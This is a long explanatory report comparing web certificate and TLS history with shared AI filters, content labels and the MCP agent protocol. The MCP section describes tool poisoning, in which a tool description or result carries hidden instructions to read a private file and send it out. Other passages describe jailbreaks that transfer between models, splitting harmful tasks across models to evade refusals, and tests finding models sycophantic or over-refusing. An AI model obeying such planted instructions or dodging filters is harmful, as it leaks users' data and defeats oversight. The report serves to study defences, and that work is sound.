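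The European Union has tried to take back some of this control. Its law on electronic identity lets governments approve and supervise companies that issue "qualified" website certificates, which name the person or organisation behind a site. Browser makers used to be free to ignore these certificates, but Article 45 of the law, as amended in 2024, requires browsers to recognise them and display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way. Supporters argued that people should be able to see who runs a website, and that authorities under European supervision should not need permission from foreign companies. Chrome and Firefox had moved verified company names out of the address bar in 2019 because Google's research suggested that users didn't notice when the names were missing.

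Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the draft in November 2023, warning that a government that controlled one approved authority could intercept traffic far beyond its borders. The draft also barred browser makers from adding their own security requirements, possibly including public logging. Official approval offered little reassurance, since DigiNotar had also held it.

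The final law meets some of these objections. Its preamble says that browser makers remain free to protect encryption and check domains as they think best. They may also take precautionary measures against a certificate if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach. They must then notify the authorities, and a supervisor can ask them to restore trust after an investigation. ETSI, a European standards body, has specified a design in which an ordinary certificate, issued by an authority on the browser's own list, secures the connection, and a qualified certificate only supplies the site owner's name. A false qualified certificate could then show the wrong name but could not by itself let anyone read the traffic.

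The law would probably not have prevented a quick block on eMudhra's eight weak keys, since Wayne's signatures proved the flaw. Its effect on a case like Entrust or the G1 root is less clear. Google acted in those cases because it had lost confidence in an authority, without evidence that anyone could forge a particular certificate. A supervisor might reasonably demand stronger evidence before letting a private company shut down an approved business, and users would remain exposed while the two sides argued.

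Kazakhstan showed how a government could abuse a trusted root. In July 2019 the country's internet providers told customers to install a government certificate on their devices. The state could then issue its own certificate for facebook.com, decrypt the traffic, read it and pass it on to the site. The government described this as protection against hackers and fraud. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that the system targeted 37 domains, mostly social media and communication services, including some of Google's. The interception stopped after about three weeks.

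Browsers normally accept root certificates that users have installed, since employers use them to inspect traffic on company computers. But on 21 August 2019, Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the Kazakh government's root certificate even for people who had installed it. They and Microsoft did the same in December 2020, when the government tried a new certificate. The companies overrode a government and, formally, their users' choice. Few security experts objected, because citizens who needed the internet had little choice but to install the certificate.

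The European law differs greatly from Kazakhstan's case because it does not order anyone to intercept traffic. But Kazakhstan had to persuade each user to install its certificate, and browser makers could block that certificate whenever they chose. A government with an approved authority in every browser would face neither obstacle if browser makers had to keep trusting that authority.

### Heartbleed

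A flaw in shared software can be as serious as a bad certificate authority. Most web servers relied on OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL versions released over the previous two years.

TLS has an optional feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short piece of text and states its length, and the second sends the text back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte and claim to have sent 65,535. The server would then return that byte followed by roughly 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key. Attackers could repeat this without limit, and ordinary server logs did not record it.

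A team led by researchers at the University of Michigan estimated that between 24% and 55% of the HTTPS servers among the million most popular sites were initially vulnerable. Two days after the disclosure, 11% still were. Sites that installed the patch also needed new keys and certificates, because an attacker might already have the private key. Only about 10% of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14% of those kept the old key, so the new certificate gave no protection against an attacker who had stolen that key.

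OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, while some of the world's richest companies depended on it. The Linux Foundation then raised millions of dollars from technology companies for OpenSSL and similar projects. Because the code was shared, one team could fix the Heartbleed flaw for everyone, but the flaw had also exposed a large part of the web at once. A filter or permission check that most AI developers shared would carry the same risk and need a permanent maintenance budget.

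### Disguising TLS 1.3

Replacing the protocol was harder than patching a library. The IETF began work on TLS 1.3 in 2014 and removed many old methods, including the kind of key exchange that let anyone who stole a server's private key decrypt recorded traffic. A US banking group asked to keep that exchange because banks used it to monitor their internal networks, but the IETF refused.

Old equipment was a bigger obstacle. Many firewalls and filters read the unencrypted start of a TLS connection, and some cut off any connection they did not recognize. Some web servers did the same when a browser offered a version they did not support, although the standard required them to reply with the newest one they did. Browsers had once responded by retrying with an older version. Attackers learned to block the first attempt, and in October 2014 an attack called POODLE used this method to force browsers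 back to the insecure SSL 3.0.

In February 2017 Google turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 in Chrome. Chromebooks in a Maryland school district lost their connections because of a filtering product on the network, and Google turned the draft off. The designers then changed the protocol so that a connection looks to a firewall like two computers resuming an earlier TLS 1.2 session. The browser's first message lists the version as TLS 1.2 and puts the real version in an added field that old equipment ignores. Both sides also send parts of the older protocol that no longer do anything. The IETF published the standard in August 2018.

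Google's engineers also tried to keep the problem from recurring by having Chrome add random, meaningless entries to the lists of options it sends when opening a connection. Correct software ignores these entries. Chrome does not work with a product that rejects unknown options, so the manufacturer will probably notice the fault before selling thousands of units.

### Chrome's deadline for P-256

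On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome intends to stop trusting authority keys that use P-256, a common elliptic curve with 256-bit keys, from 15 March 2027. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Sites and authorities have 102 days to prepare, whereas Symantec's customers had about 15 months.

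Google also encourages websites to stop using P-256 for their own keys, but the deadline does not cover those keys. Authorities probably come first because an attacker who worked out an authority's key could impersonate any site, whereas a website's key would only let the attacker impersonate that site.

Google explains the change briefly, citing "increased urgency" and the protection of traffic from "emerging attacks", but names no particular attack on P-256. It presents the change as part of the move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods designed to resist quantum computers. It says replacement certificates should ideally come from authorities that meet a US National Security Agency standard, and links to a 1 December advisory that calls for immediate action on post-quantum cryptography. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, published by The Record that month, reported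 that unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

Two days after Google's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Google's announcement does not mention the companies' work, so any link between that work and the P-256 deadline is conjecture.

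The March deadline will not make certificates safe from quantum computers, because authorities can switch to a larger elliptic curve or another older type of key, which a powerful enough quantum computer could also break. Post-quantum signatures are much larger than current ones. A P-256 signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, the main US post-quantum standard for signatures, takes 2,420, and a browser checks several signatures each time it connects.

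Google's longer-term answer is Merkle Tree Certificates, which borrow the tree of hashes from Certificate Transparency. An authority signs the top of a tree that covers many certificates, and a website sends a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. A browser that already has the signed top needs only that proof. Google expects authorities to offer these certificates very early in 2027, and most other major browser makers have said they will support them.

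## Shared filters and content labels for AI, 2021 to 2026

Shared filters and content labels, two of the candidates for an AI safety layer, deal with the content itself, whereas TLS protects a message whatever it contains. Developers can already adopt open versions of both filters and labels, and European law now requires some labelling.

### How a filter scores a request

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early shared filter that Meta, the owner of Facebook, released in December 2023. The filter is a fairly small language model that runs alongside a chatbot. For each check, it receives the conversation so far, a numbered list of forbidden categories with explanations, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, and the required answer format. Its answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and an "unsafe" answer also lists the categories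 that apply.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it writes one. The filter's score is the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first word. A developer who sets the cut-off at 0.5 will block a request that scores 0.7, while one who sets it at 0.9 will let it through. A lower cut-off catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

Requests and replies need separate judgements. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is acceptable, but the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which counts as criminal planning.

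Meta's staff labelled about 14,000 requests and replies to train and test the Llama Guard filter. They wrote their own list of six categories because no standard list existed. Llama Guard was hard to compare with other filters because each developer had defined its categories differently.

### Common categories and competing filters

MLCommons, an association of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, has since produced the closest thing to a standard list. Its AILuminate benchmark tests how chatbots respond to dangerous or unwanted requests. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, define 12 hazard categories in three groups:

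- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas.
- **Nonphysical:** nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy.
- **Contextual:** sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law.

The definitions are meant to make each judgement repeatable. A reply may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. A bank robber in a story may urge on an accomplice, but the chatbot may not encourage a user to rob a bank. Graders check whether medical advice includes a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is true. That makes the check easier to repeat, but a reply can pass it and still give dangerous advice.

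Developers can leave out the two contextual categories where they don't apply. Erotic writing, for example, would be a hazard in an app for children but might be a feature in one for adults.

Other developers have partly adopted the list. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, a guide to a later version of Meta's filter, that version bases its categories on those of MLCommons. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose staff have contributed to its working group, but contributing does not oblige a company to block anything.

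Two major open filters from October 2025 did not follow a shared standard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a filter that uses nine categories, including "politically sensitive topics", and covers 119 languages and dialects. The filter adds a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on the context.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy the developer supplies with each request, rather than a fixed list. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for new or changing harms, and when a developer has too few examples to train a classifier. OpenAI has also published ready-made policies on teenagers' safety that developers can insert into such a filter. Developers who use these policies share the same rules but can choose their own filter.

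This flexibility reduces accuracy and requires more computing power. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the filter received several policies at once and succeeded only if it gave the right verdict on all of them. The larger version succeeded in 46.3% of cases. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still perform better. For its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content a slower model of this kind should examine.

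Developers have many filters to choose from but few ways to compare them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, says that developers struggle to find a filter that suits their needs, and it calls for a standard way to report what each filter does.

### How often filters agree

Two filters can agree often just because most content is harmless. Suppose each flags 10% of messages at random. They will both pass 81% and both flag 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time by chance. Researchers therefore use a measure called Cohen's kappa:

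kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two filters agree on 90% of messages, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three filters of similar size on about 308,000 sentences from the web. Agreement between Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and a research filter called MD-Judge, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.60. Llama Guard 3's agreement was 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Differences in the filters' categories explain much of the disagreement. Among sentences that had passed four simpler filters, more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and the portrayal of groups.

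Agreement was somewhat better on chatbot replies. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before answering, reports a kappa of 0.66 between the filters Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 to 0.48 for the other pairs of automated judges. Averaged over many replies, the judges' verdicts still showed broadly the same trends. That may be enough for comparing AI models, but it is little help to a user when one product answers a harmless question and another blocks it.

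Tests differ in what they count as harmful, so a filter's score can depend partly on the test's definition. Alibaba scored its largest Qwen3Guard model once with "controversial" content counted as unsafe and once with it counted as safe. On a test set called Aegis, the model scored 91.4 out of 100 under the strict definition and 76.0 under the loose one. On a test set from OpenAI, it scored 68.8 under the strict definition and 81.3 under the loose one.

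Human reviewers often disagree with filters about what should be removed. In the study by Stranisci and colleagues, two linguistics students would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that filters flagged. The sample of 500 sentences deliberately included many disputed cases, and the students agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.46), so the result does not show that nine in ten flags are wrong in normal use.

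### Other languages and other rules

A shared filter would have to work for developers and users around the world. *Exstill* (November 2026) introduces its own filters and compares six filters on 72,229 items in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. On non-English requests, a mid-sized Qwen3Guard scored 88.3, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 83.4 and Llama Guard 4 scored 56.3. The best of the paper's own filters scored 87.7.

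Local law is a harder test for filters than translation. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI models to extract rules from 17 regulatory documents and to write requests in 13 language settings that broke or respected those rules. They then reworded the harmful requests to sound like professional or official enquiries. The table shows how many violations five existing filters caught.

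| Filter | Plain violations caught | Reworded violations caught | Harmless reworded requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (small version) | 46% | 47% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% | 16% | 1% |
| PolyGuard | 67% | 21% | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard (largest version) | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 94% | 72% | 0% |

The small Llama Guard did no better than chance, since it flagged harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones. gpt-oss-safeguard did far better than the others, but it had the advantage that Zhao and colleagues gave it the relevant rule with each request. The other filters had to rely on built-in categories, which were not designed for cases such as a national rule on how companies should develop AI. The result is therefore better evidence that fixed categories fail to cover local law than that the filters are bad at their intended job. Zhao and colleagues also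 built a competing filter, which came first in their test.

Giving a filter the rules solves only part of the problem. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests filters on whole policies and reports that those designed to accept custom rules do well when the rules are simple. Their performance drops sharply when one rule depends on another or the policy introduces an unfamiliar framework, both of which are common in real laws.

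### Why false alarms outnumber catches

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million requests, the filter catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the requests it flags are harmful.

The share of correct alarms, called precision, depends on how common harmful requests are:

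precision = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it flags. With the same filter and a million requests:

| Harmful requests | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 4,950 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 4,995 | 17% |
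| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | about 5,000 | 2% |

A developer who tests a filter on a dataset in which half the content is harmful will therefore be badly misled about its precision in use. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives a measured example from outside AI safety. At least 91% of a detector's alarms were correct on two datasets where its target was very common, but only 18% were correct on a third, where the target made up about a tenth of the data.

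A browser avoids this problem when it checks a signature. A guessed signature has far less than one chance in 10^38 of passing, so false acceptances stay negligible even over trillions of connections. A browser that works correctly also never rejects a properly made signature.

Measured false-alarm rates are often much higher than 0.5%. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), two open filters blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions, but a small version of Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, and Google's ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a filter for Polish, found that multilingual filters wrongly flagged about one in six Polish prompts, judged by the filters' own policies. At that rate, a million harmless prompts would produce more than 160,000 false alarms.

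A filter with a narrower purpose can do better. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that classifiers trained mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons cut the success rate of simulated attacks on one of its models from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which is still about 3,800 more refusals per million requests.

It also helps to have a second filter re-examine flagged requests. If it had the same error rates as the first, then of the 5,099 requests flagged in the example above, about 98 correct alarms and 25 false ones would remain, raising precision to 80%. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only at important moments, such as before a large payment, when attacks are more common and resolving a false alarm may take no more than a phone call.

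### When many products share a weakness

Filters built by different companies make some of the same mistakes. Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard come from organisations on three continents and often disagree, but all three flagged sentences mentioning transgender people about one and a half times as often as those mentioning cisgender people. Stranisci and colleagues found a similar pattern for Central Americans. A second filter may therefore repeat the first one's errors about these groups.

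AI models share weaknesses too. MLCommons tested 39 models, and all did worse under deliberate attack than their ordinary safety ratings would suggest. This shows that weakness is widespread, though each model could have had a different flaw. In 2023 a team led from Carnegie Mellon University found more direct evidence of shared flaws when attacks developed on openly published models also worked on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only about 2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude.

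OpenAI and Anthropic looked for such differences in mid-2025 by running their own safety tests on each other's models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved well on most of the same tests. Nearly every model from both companies was sometimes too ready to agree with users. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more errors. A shared safeguard tuned to one company's models could therefore have missed the other's worst failures.

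Whether developers should share a filter depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose ten AI products each use a filter that misses 1% of attacks. If the filters fail independently, an attacker who needs help from only one product and tries all ten has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of getting through. If all ten products use the same filter, the chance is 1%, but an attack that works on one product works on all ten.

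A person seeking weapon instructions needs only one success, so ten products with the same good filter are safer than ten with different ones. With different filters, the weakest sets the level of protection, as with certificate authorities. But someone may instead want to corrupt as many products as possible at once, and a shared filter makes this easier. On average, 1% of products fail in both cases, but with a shared filter they all fail together.

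Using two different filters inside each product would guard better against both attackers, to the extent that the filters make different mistakes. Developers would have to pay for two checks and accept that their products would refuse any harmless request that either filter blocked.

Another drawback of an openly published filter is that attackers can practise against their own copy without anyone noticing. ROOST, a nonprofit that worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, describes the filter in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. This protects small developers from a supplier that changes its prices or closes down. But nobody can recall a version with a serious flaw either, and users may be slow to replace it, as many websites were slow to finish the repair after Heartbleed even though a patch was available.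 MLCommons keeps secret the models that grade AILuminate. If it published them, a developer could use them as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe product.

### Can a model be safe by itself?

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in an essay that safety is, with a few exceptions, not a property of an AI model. One of their examples is a request for a persuasive email. A company might send the email to advertise a product, and a criminal might send the same text with a link to a fake bank website. The model receives only the request, so neither it nor a filter on its output can distinguish the two uses. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse belong elsewhere, for instance in the email service, which can check the sender and the link.

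A criminal can also hide the purpose of a request. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that someone could split a harmful task between a capable model that refuses malicious requests and a weaker one that does not, and achieve more than with either alone. Each request to the capable model could look innocent.

The argument is weaker for material that is dangerous in almost any setting, such as detailed instructions for a nerve agent, because a filter for it needs little information about the user. AILuminate's division of hazards into physical, nonphysical and contextual roughly reflects this difference, although its self-harm category, which is classed as physical, includes requests whose meaning depends on who is asking.

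Another reply is that a developer can supply some of the missing context. It may know that its product is for hospital pharmacists, or that one account has sent a hundred slightly different versions of the same request. A filter that accepts a custom policy can be told about the pharmacists, though *SafePyramid* suggests that it will perform poorly with complicated instructions. Only the company running the service can see the repeated requests, so that information is hard to build into a filter that everyone downloads.

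Filters can also be worth using if they only slow down careless or unskilled users. That is a reasonable case for including them as one safeguard among several, but it is a much weaker assurance than a browser's certificate check provides. The most promising shared filter would cover a short list of things that almost nobody has a good reason to request, and developers would decide the rest for each product.

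### How a content label works

A content label avoids much of this difficulty because it records where a file came from without judging whether it is harmful. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, Intel, Arm and Truepic founded C2PA, the coalition that writes the common format for signed labels, in 2021. With a news photograph, the format works like this:

1. The camera writes a record of facts such as the time and the device. An AI image generator would instead record that AI made the picture.
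2. The camera computes a hash of the image and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a private key and attaches the record, the signature and its certificate to the file.
4. If an editor crops the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.
5. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and follows the certificate to an authority on C2PA's trust list. It should also check whether anyone has revoked the certificate.

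The trust list works like a browser's list of root certificates. But a picture without a label opens normally, whereas a TLS connection fails if the certificate is missing. Anyone can remove a label by taking a screenshot. Viewers cannot treat a missing label as a warning sign as long as most genuine pictures also lack one. Browsers had the same problem with unencrypted pages before HTTPS became common.

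Watermarks are harder to remove by accident because they are hidden in the content itself. An image generator can slightly adjust the pixels, and a language model can slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that a matching detector recognises. False alarms are again a problem because the detector estimates how likely it is that the pattern arose by chance, and short texts provide little evidence for that estimate.

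### A genuine signature on a false picture

Nikon added C2PA labels to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Photographers could apply to Nikon for a certificate and load it onto the camera. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken.

The flaw was in a feature for combining several exposures, which accepted an image file from another camera. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out that Horshack did not have to break the camera's cryptography. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, producing a mathematically valid signature that supported a false statement.

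Nikon suspended the service and revoked all its certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that cameras already holding a certificate could still sign new pictures if their owners did not connect them to Nikon's service. More seriously, the available checking tools did not check for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting, so they still accepted the false pictures. When Horshack turned the check on, the pictures correctly failed it. heise online's *Photo news* compares Nikon's certificates with those used by websites and also says that Nikon could not fix the problem alone.

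DigiNotar's false certificates stopped working in ordinary browsers once a few browser makers blocked them. No photo viewer is as widely used as those browsers, and in September 2025 nobody could make the various C2PA tools check by default whether a certificate had been revoked.

### Whether platforms keep the labels

Labels are of little use if social media platforms remove or hide them. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA label to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description viewers had to open. The same month *Indicator*, a publication on online deception, reported that large platforms had labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-generated test posts.

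These tests checked what users could see, so a platform could have read a label and still failed because it didn't display it. The platforms had little reason to display labels, since they pay to process them and a notice that a popular video is fake may reduce its audience. Several of the companies that run these platforms are members of C2PA, so supporting the format was not enough to get labels shown.

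### Labelling becomes a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act has required labelling since 2 August 2026. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, explains that providers of AI systems must mark generated or manipulated content in machine-readable form. Organisations that use the systems, which the law calls deployers, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

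Systems on the European market before that date had four more months, until 2 December 2026, to comply with the marking rule, as Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act does not prescribe C2PA. A voluntary code of practice, published in June, sets out practical steps for complying. The law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). Some developers have also explained their own methods. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic set out how it would mark text from Claude, and experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

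Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a provider can fully obey the marking rule without informing a person who receives a fake picture in a group chat. Only a detector can read the mark, and most people have no access to one. The deployer's duty fills part of this gap, but it does not help when the sender is a fraudster. Somebody between the AI developer and the viewer has to read the mark and display the result.

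California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, requires online platforms as well as AI providers to support content labels. Its rules for AI providers with more than a million monthly users take effect on the same date as the European rules. These providers must put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio they generate, but not in text, and offer a free tool for detecting them. From January 2027, large online platforms must look for origin data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users when it is available, and avoid knowingly removing it where technically feasible. Makers of cameras and phones must offer labels on new devices from 2028. The law does not require platforms to reject unlabelled pictures or mark them as suspicious, so a forger who removes a picture's label will still be able to post it.

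## Common protocols for AI agents, 2024 to 2026

AI agents can delete files, send emails and spend money, so their safety depends on which tools they can use and who gave them permission, as well as on the output that filters and labels deal with. Most large developers of agents now support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting agents to tools. Developers published tens of thousands of MCP servers within 15 months, although the protocol's first version did not require remote servers to check who was connecting.

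### One tool call

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an AI application to use a calendar, a database and an email service generally had to write a separate connector for each. Five applications and 100 tools could need up to 500 connectors. With a common format, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 105.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. The AI application contains a small program called a client, which exchanges messages with a server that offers tools. The server can run on the user's own computer or elsewhere on the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, uses a weather service as its example. If a user asks whether to take a coat in New York, the exchange goes like this:

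1. The client asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server lists a tool named get_weather, with a description in plain English and the input it needs, a city name or zip code.
3. The application gives this description to the AI model along with the user's question. The model selects the tool and fills in "New York".
4. The client sends the call to the server, along with the protocol version and the client's own name.
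5. The server looks up the weather and returns a line of text: 72°F and partly cloudy.
6. The client passes the text to the model, which answers the user.

The model reads the tool's description and the returned text the same way it reads the user's question, so a malicious server can hide instructions in either one. For example, the hidden text could instruct the model to read a private file and include its contents in the next call. Hiding instructions in the description is called tool poisoning.

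The specification uses MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations. Servers must control access to their tools, and clients must treat a server's labels for how its tools behave as untrusted unless the server is trusted. But the specification only recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call and that the client show the user what it is about to send, so an application without either safeguard can still connect to every server.

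### How MCP spread

OpenAI began supporting MCP in March 2025, four months after the protocol's release. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found 73,338 potential MCP servers in public listings by February 2026. Removing duplicates, entries that nobody had marked as a favourite, and entries that were not working servers with clearly described tools left 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools.

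Bucknall and colleagues note that the internet took about two decades to reach a number of computers comparable to the first figure. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because an MCP server can be a short program that takes an afternoon to write. The share of new servers with clear signs that AI helped write them rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

By July 2026, the main MCP software kits had almost half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a fourfold rise that year. There are far fewer users than downloads, because automated systems often download the same software again when they set up a new machine.

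Stein estimated from downloads that tools for altering something, such as a file or an account, rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most were for software development, and relatively few were for high-stakes tasks such as moving money.

Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents work with each other, including across companies. A traveller's agent might use MCP to check a calendar and A2A to ask an airline's agent to change a flight. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that lists what it can do. Another agent can then send it a task, which may take hours and involve further questions.

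Such connections make shared rules more important. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can govern every agent in a system it runs alone, but loses that power when its agents deal with other companies' agents. On the open internet, it also depends on public infrastructure that nobody fully controls. They list standards for agent identity among what is still missing.

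### The price of adding security later

In October 2026, Bucknall and colleagues used the history of the internet to argue that security becomes harder to add to an agent protocol as more people use it, and that too few people and companies control MCP.

The internet began as a network of academics who largely trusted one another. Its basic protocols could not verify the stated source of a message, so an attacker could pose as a trusted computer. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, thought to be about a tenth of those connected. By the time the need for security was obvious, much software depended on the insecure protocols.

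Bucknall and colleagues divide the resulting obstacles into practical ones, such as slower software that may not work with older products, and economic ones, such as the bootstrapping problem. People also compare secure software with the insecure version they already have, and may reject drawbacks they would have accepted at the start.

MCP has the same network effects, so Bucknall and colleagues expect similar problems. They say they have found the conditions in which a security deficit could develop in MCP, but they do not claim to have measured one.

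The July 2026 release of MCP is some evidence that the protocol can still change despite its wide use. Its maintainers removed the opening handshake and the sessions that many servers relied on, and developers had to rewrite code. But the change made large services easier to run, so the companies that did the work also benefited. They would have less reason to do such work for a security fix that mainly protects other people's users.

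### The login flaw and the method that stayed

MCP's login rules show how a weak method can outlast its replacement. The rules use OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without learning the password. The user logs in on the service's own page and approves the program. The service then sends a one-time code to the program's return address, and the program exchanges the code for a token that gives it access to the account.

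The service must be able to match each return address to its program. On ordinary websites, developers usually register these addresses in advance. That is impractical when thousands of servers may receive requests from a new client, so in March 2025 the MCP specification recommended dynamic client registration, in which a program registers itself automatically.

An attacker can misuse this by registering a program whose return address is his own website. He then sends a victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim logs in and approves, the service sends the code to the attacker, who can use it to enter the victim's account.

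*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 119 servers and found at least one security flaw in every one. It found registration flaws in 115 of them (96.6%), and 114 let an anonymous program register any return address.

The 96.6% figure comes only from remote MCP servers that used OAuth and advertised dynamic registration. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 2,428 used OAuth and 1,118 of those advertised dynamic registration. From this last group, they excluded duplicates and servers they could not test safely. OAuth also has a poor record outside MCP. An earlier study they cite found that 97 of 100 providers lacked a defence against at least one known threat.

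A larger number of servers, 40.55% of the 7,973, had no login and let anyone use their tools. Most of those the researchers examined were demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one exposed more than 5,000 business records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

In November 2025 the MCP specification made a better method its first choice. A program now identifies itself by the web address of a document in which its developer lists the permitted return addresses. The server fetches this document over HTTPS, so the method relies on the web's existing certificates. An attacker cannot alter the document on a reputable developer's domain. If he publishes one on his own domain, the approval page can show the user that unfamiliar name.

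The specification kept dynamic registration as a fallback so that older software would still work. The July 2026 release declared it obsolete and announced its eventual removal, but it still works for now. The same release required at least 12 months between declaring a feature obsolete and removing it. MCP previously had no formal policy for removing features, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The wait is fair to developers, but a server that accepts both the old and new registration methods is only as safe as the weaker one, as was the case with export-grade encryption.

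### A fake package and an unsafe command

In September 2025 the security company Koi Security found a malicious MCP server that imitated one from Postmark, an email service. Postmark says the impostor published 15 versions to build trust before adding a backdoor in version 1.0.16. From then on, the package secretly copied every email that agents sent through it to an outside address. Koi's technology chief, quoted by SC Media, called it the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world.

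The backdoor did not exploit a flaw in MCP, and a dishonest email package for any other software could have done the same. The early versions were clean, so a one-time inspection would not have caught it. Somebody would have had to examine each update before users installed it. MCP has an official registry, a public catalogue of servers, but Bucknall and colleagues report that its developers left code scanning and defences against poisoned tools for later versions.

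In April 2026 a dispute began over who should prevent another kind of attack. When an MCP server runs on the user's own computer, the client starts it with a command stored in a settings file. The security company OX Security reported that the official software kits pass this command to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who can change the settings can therefore make the computer run a program they choose.

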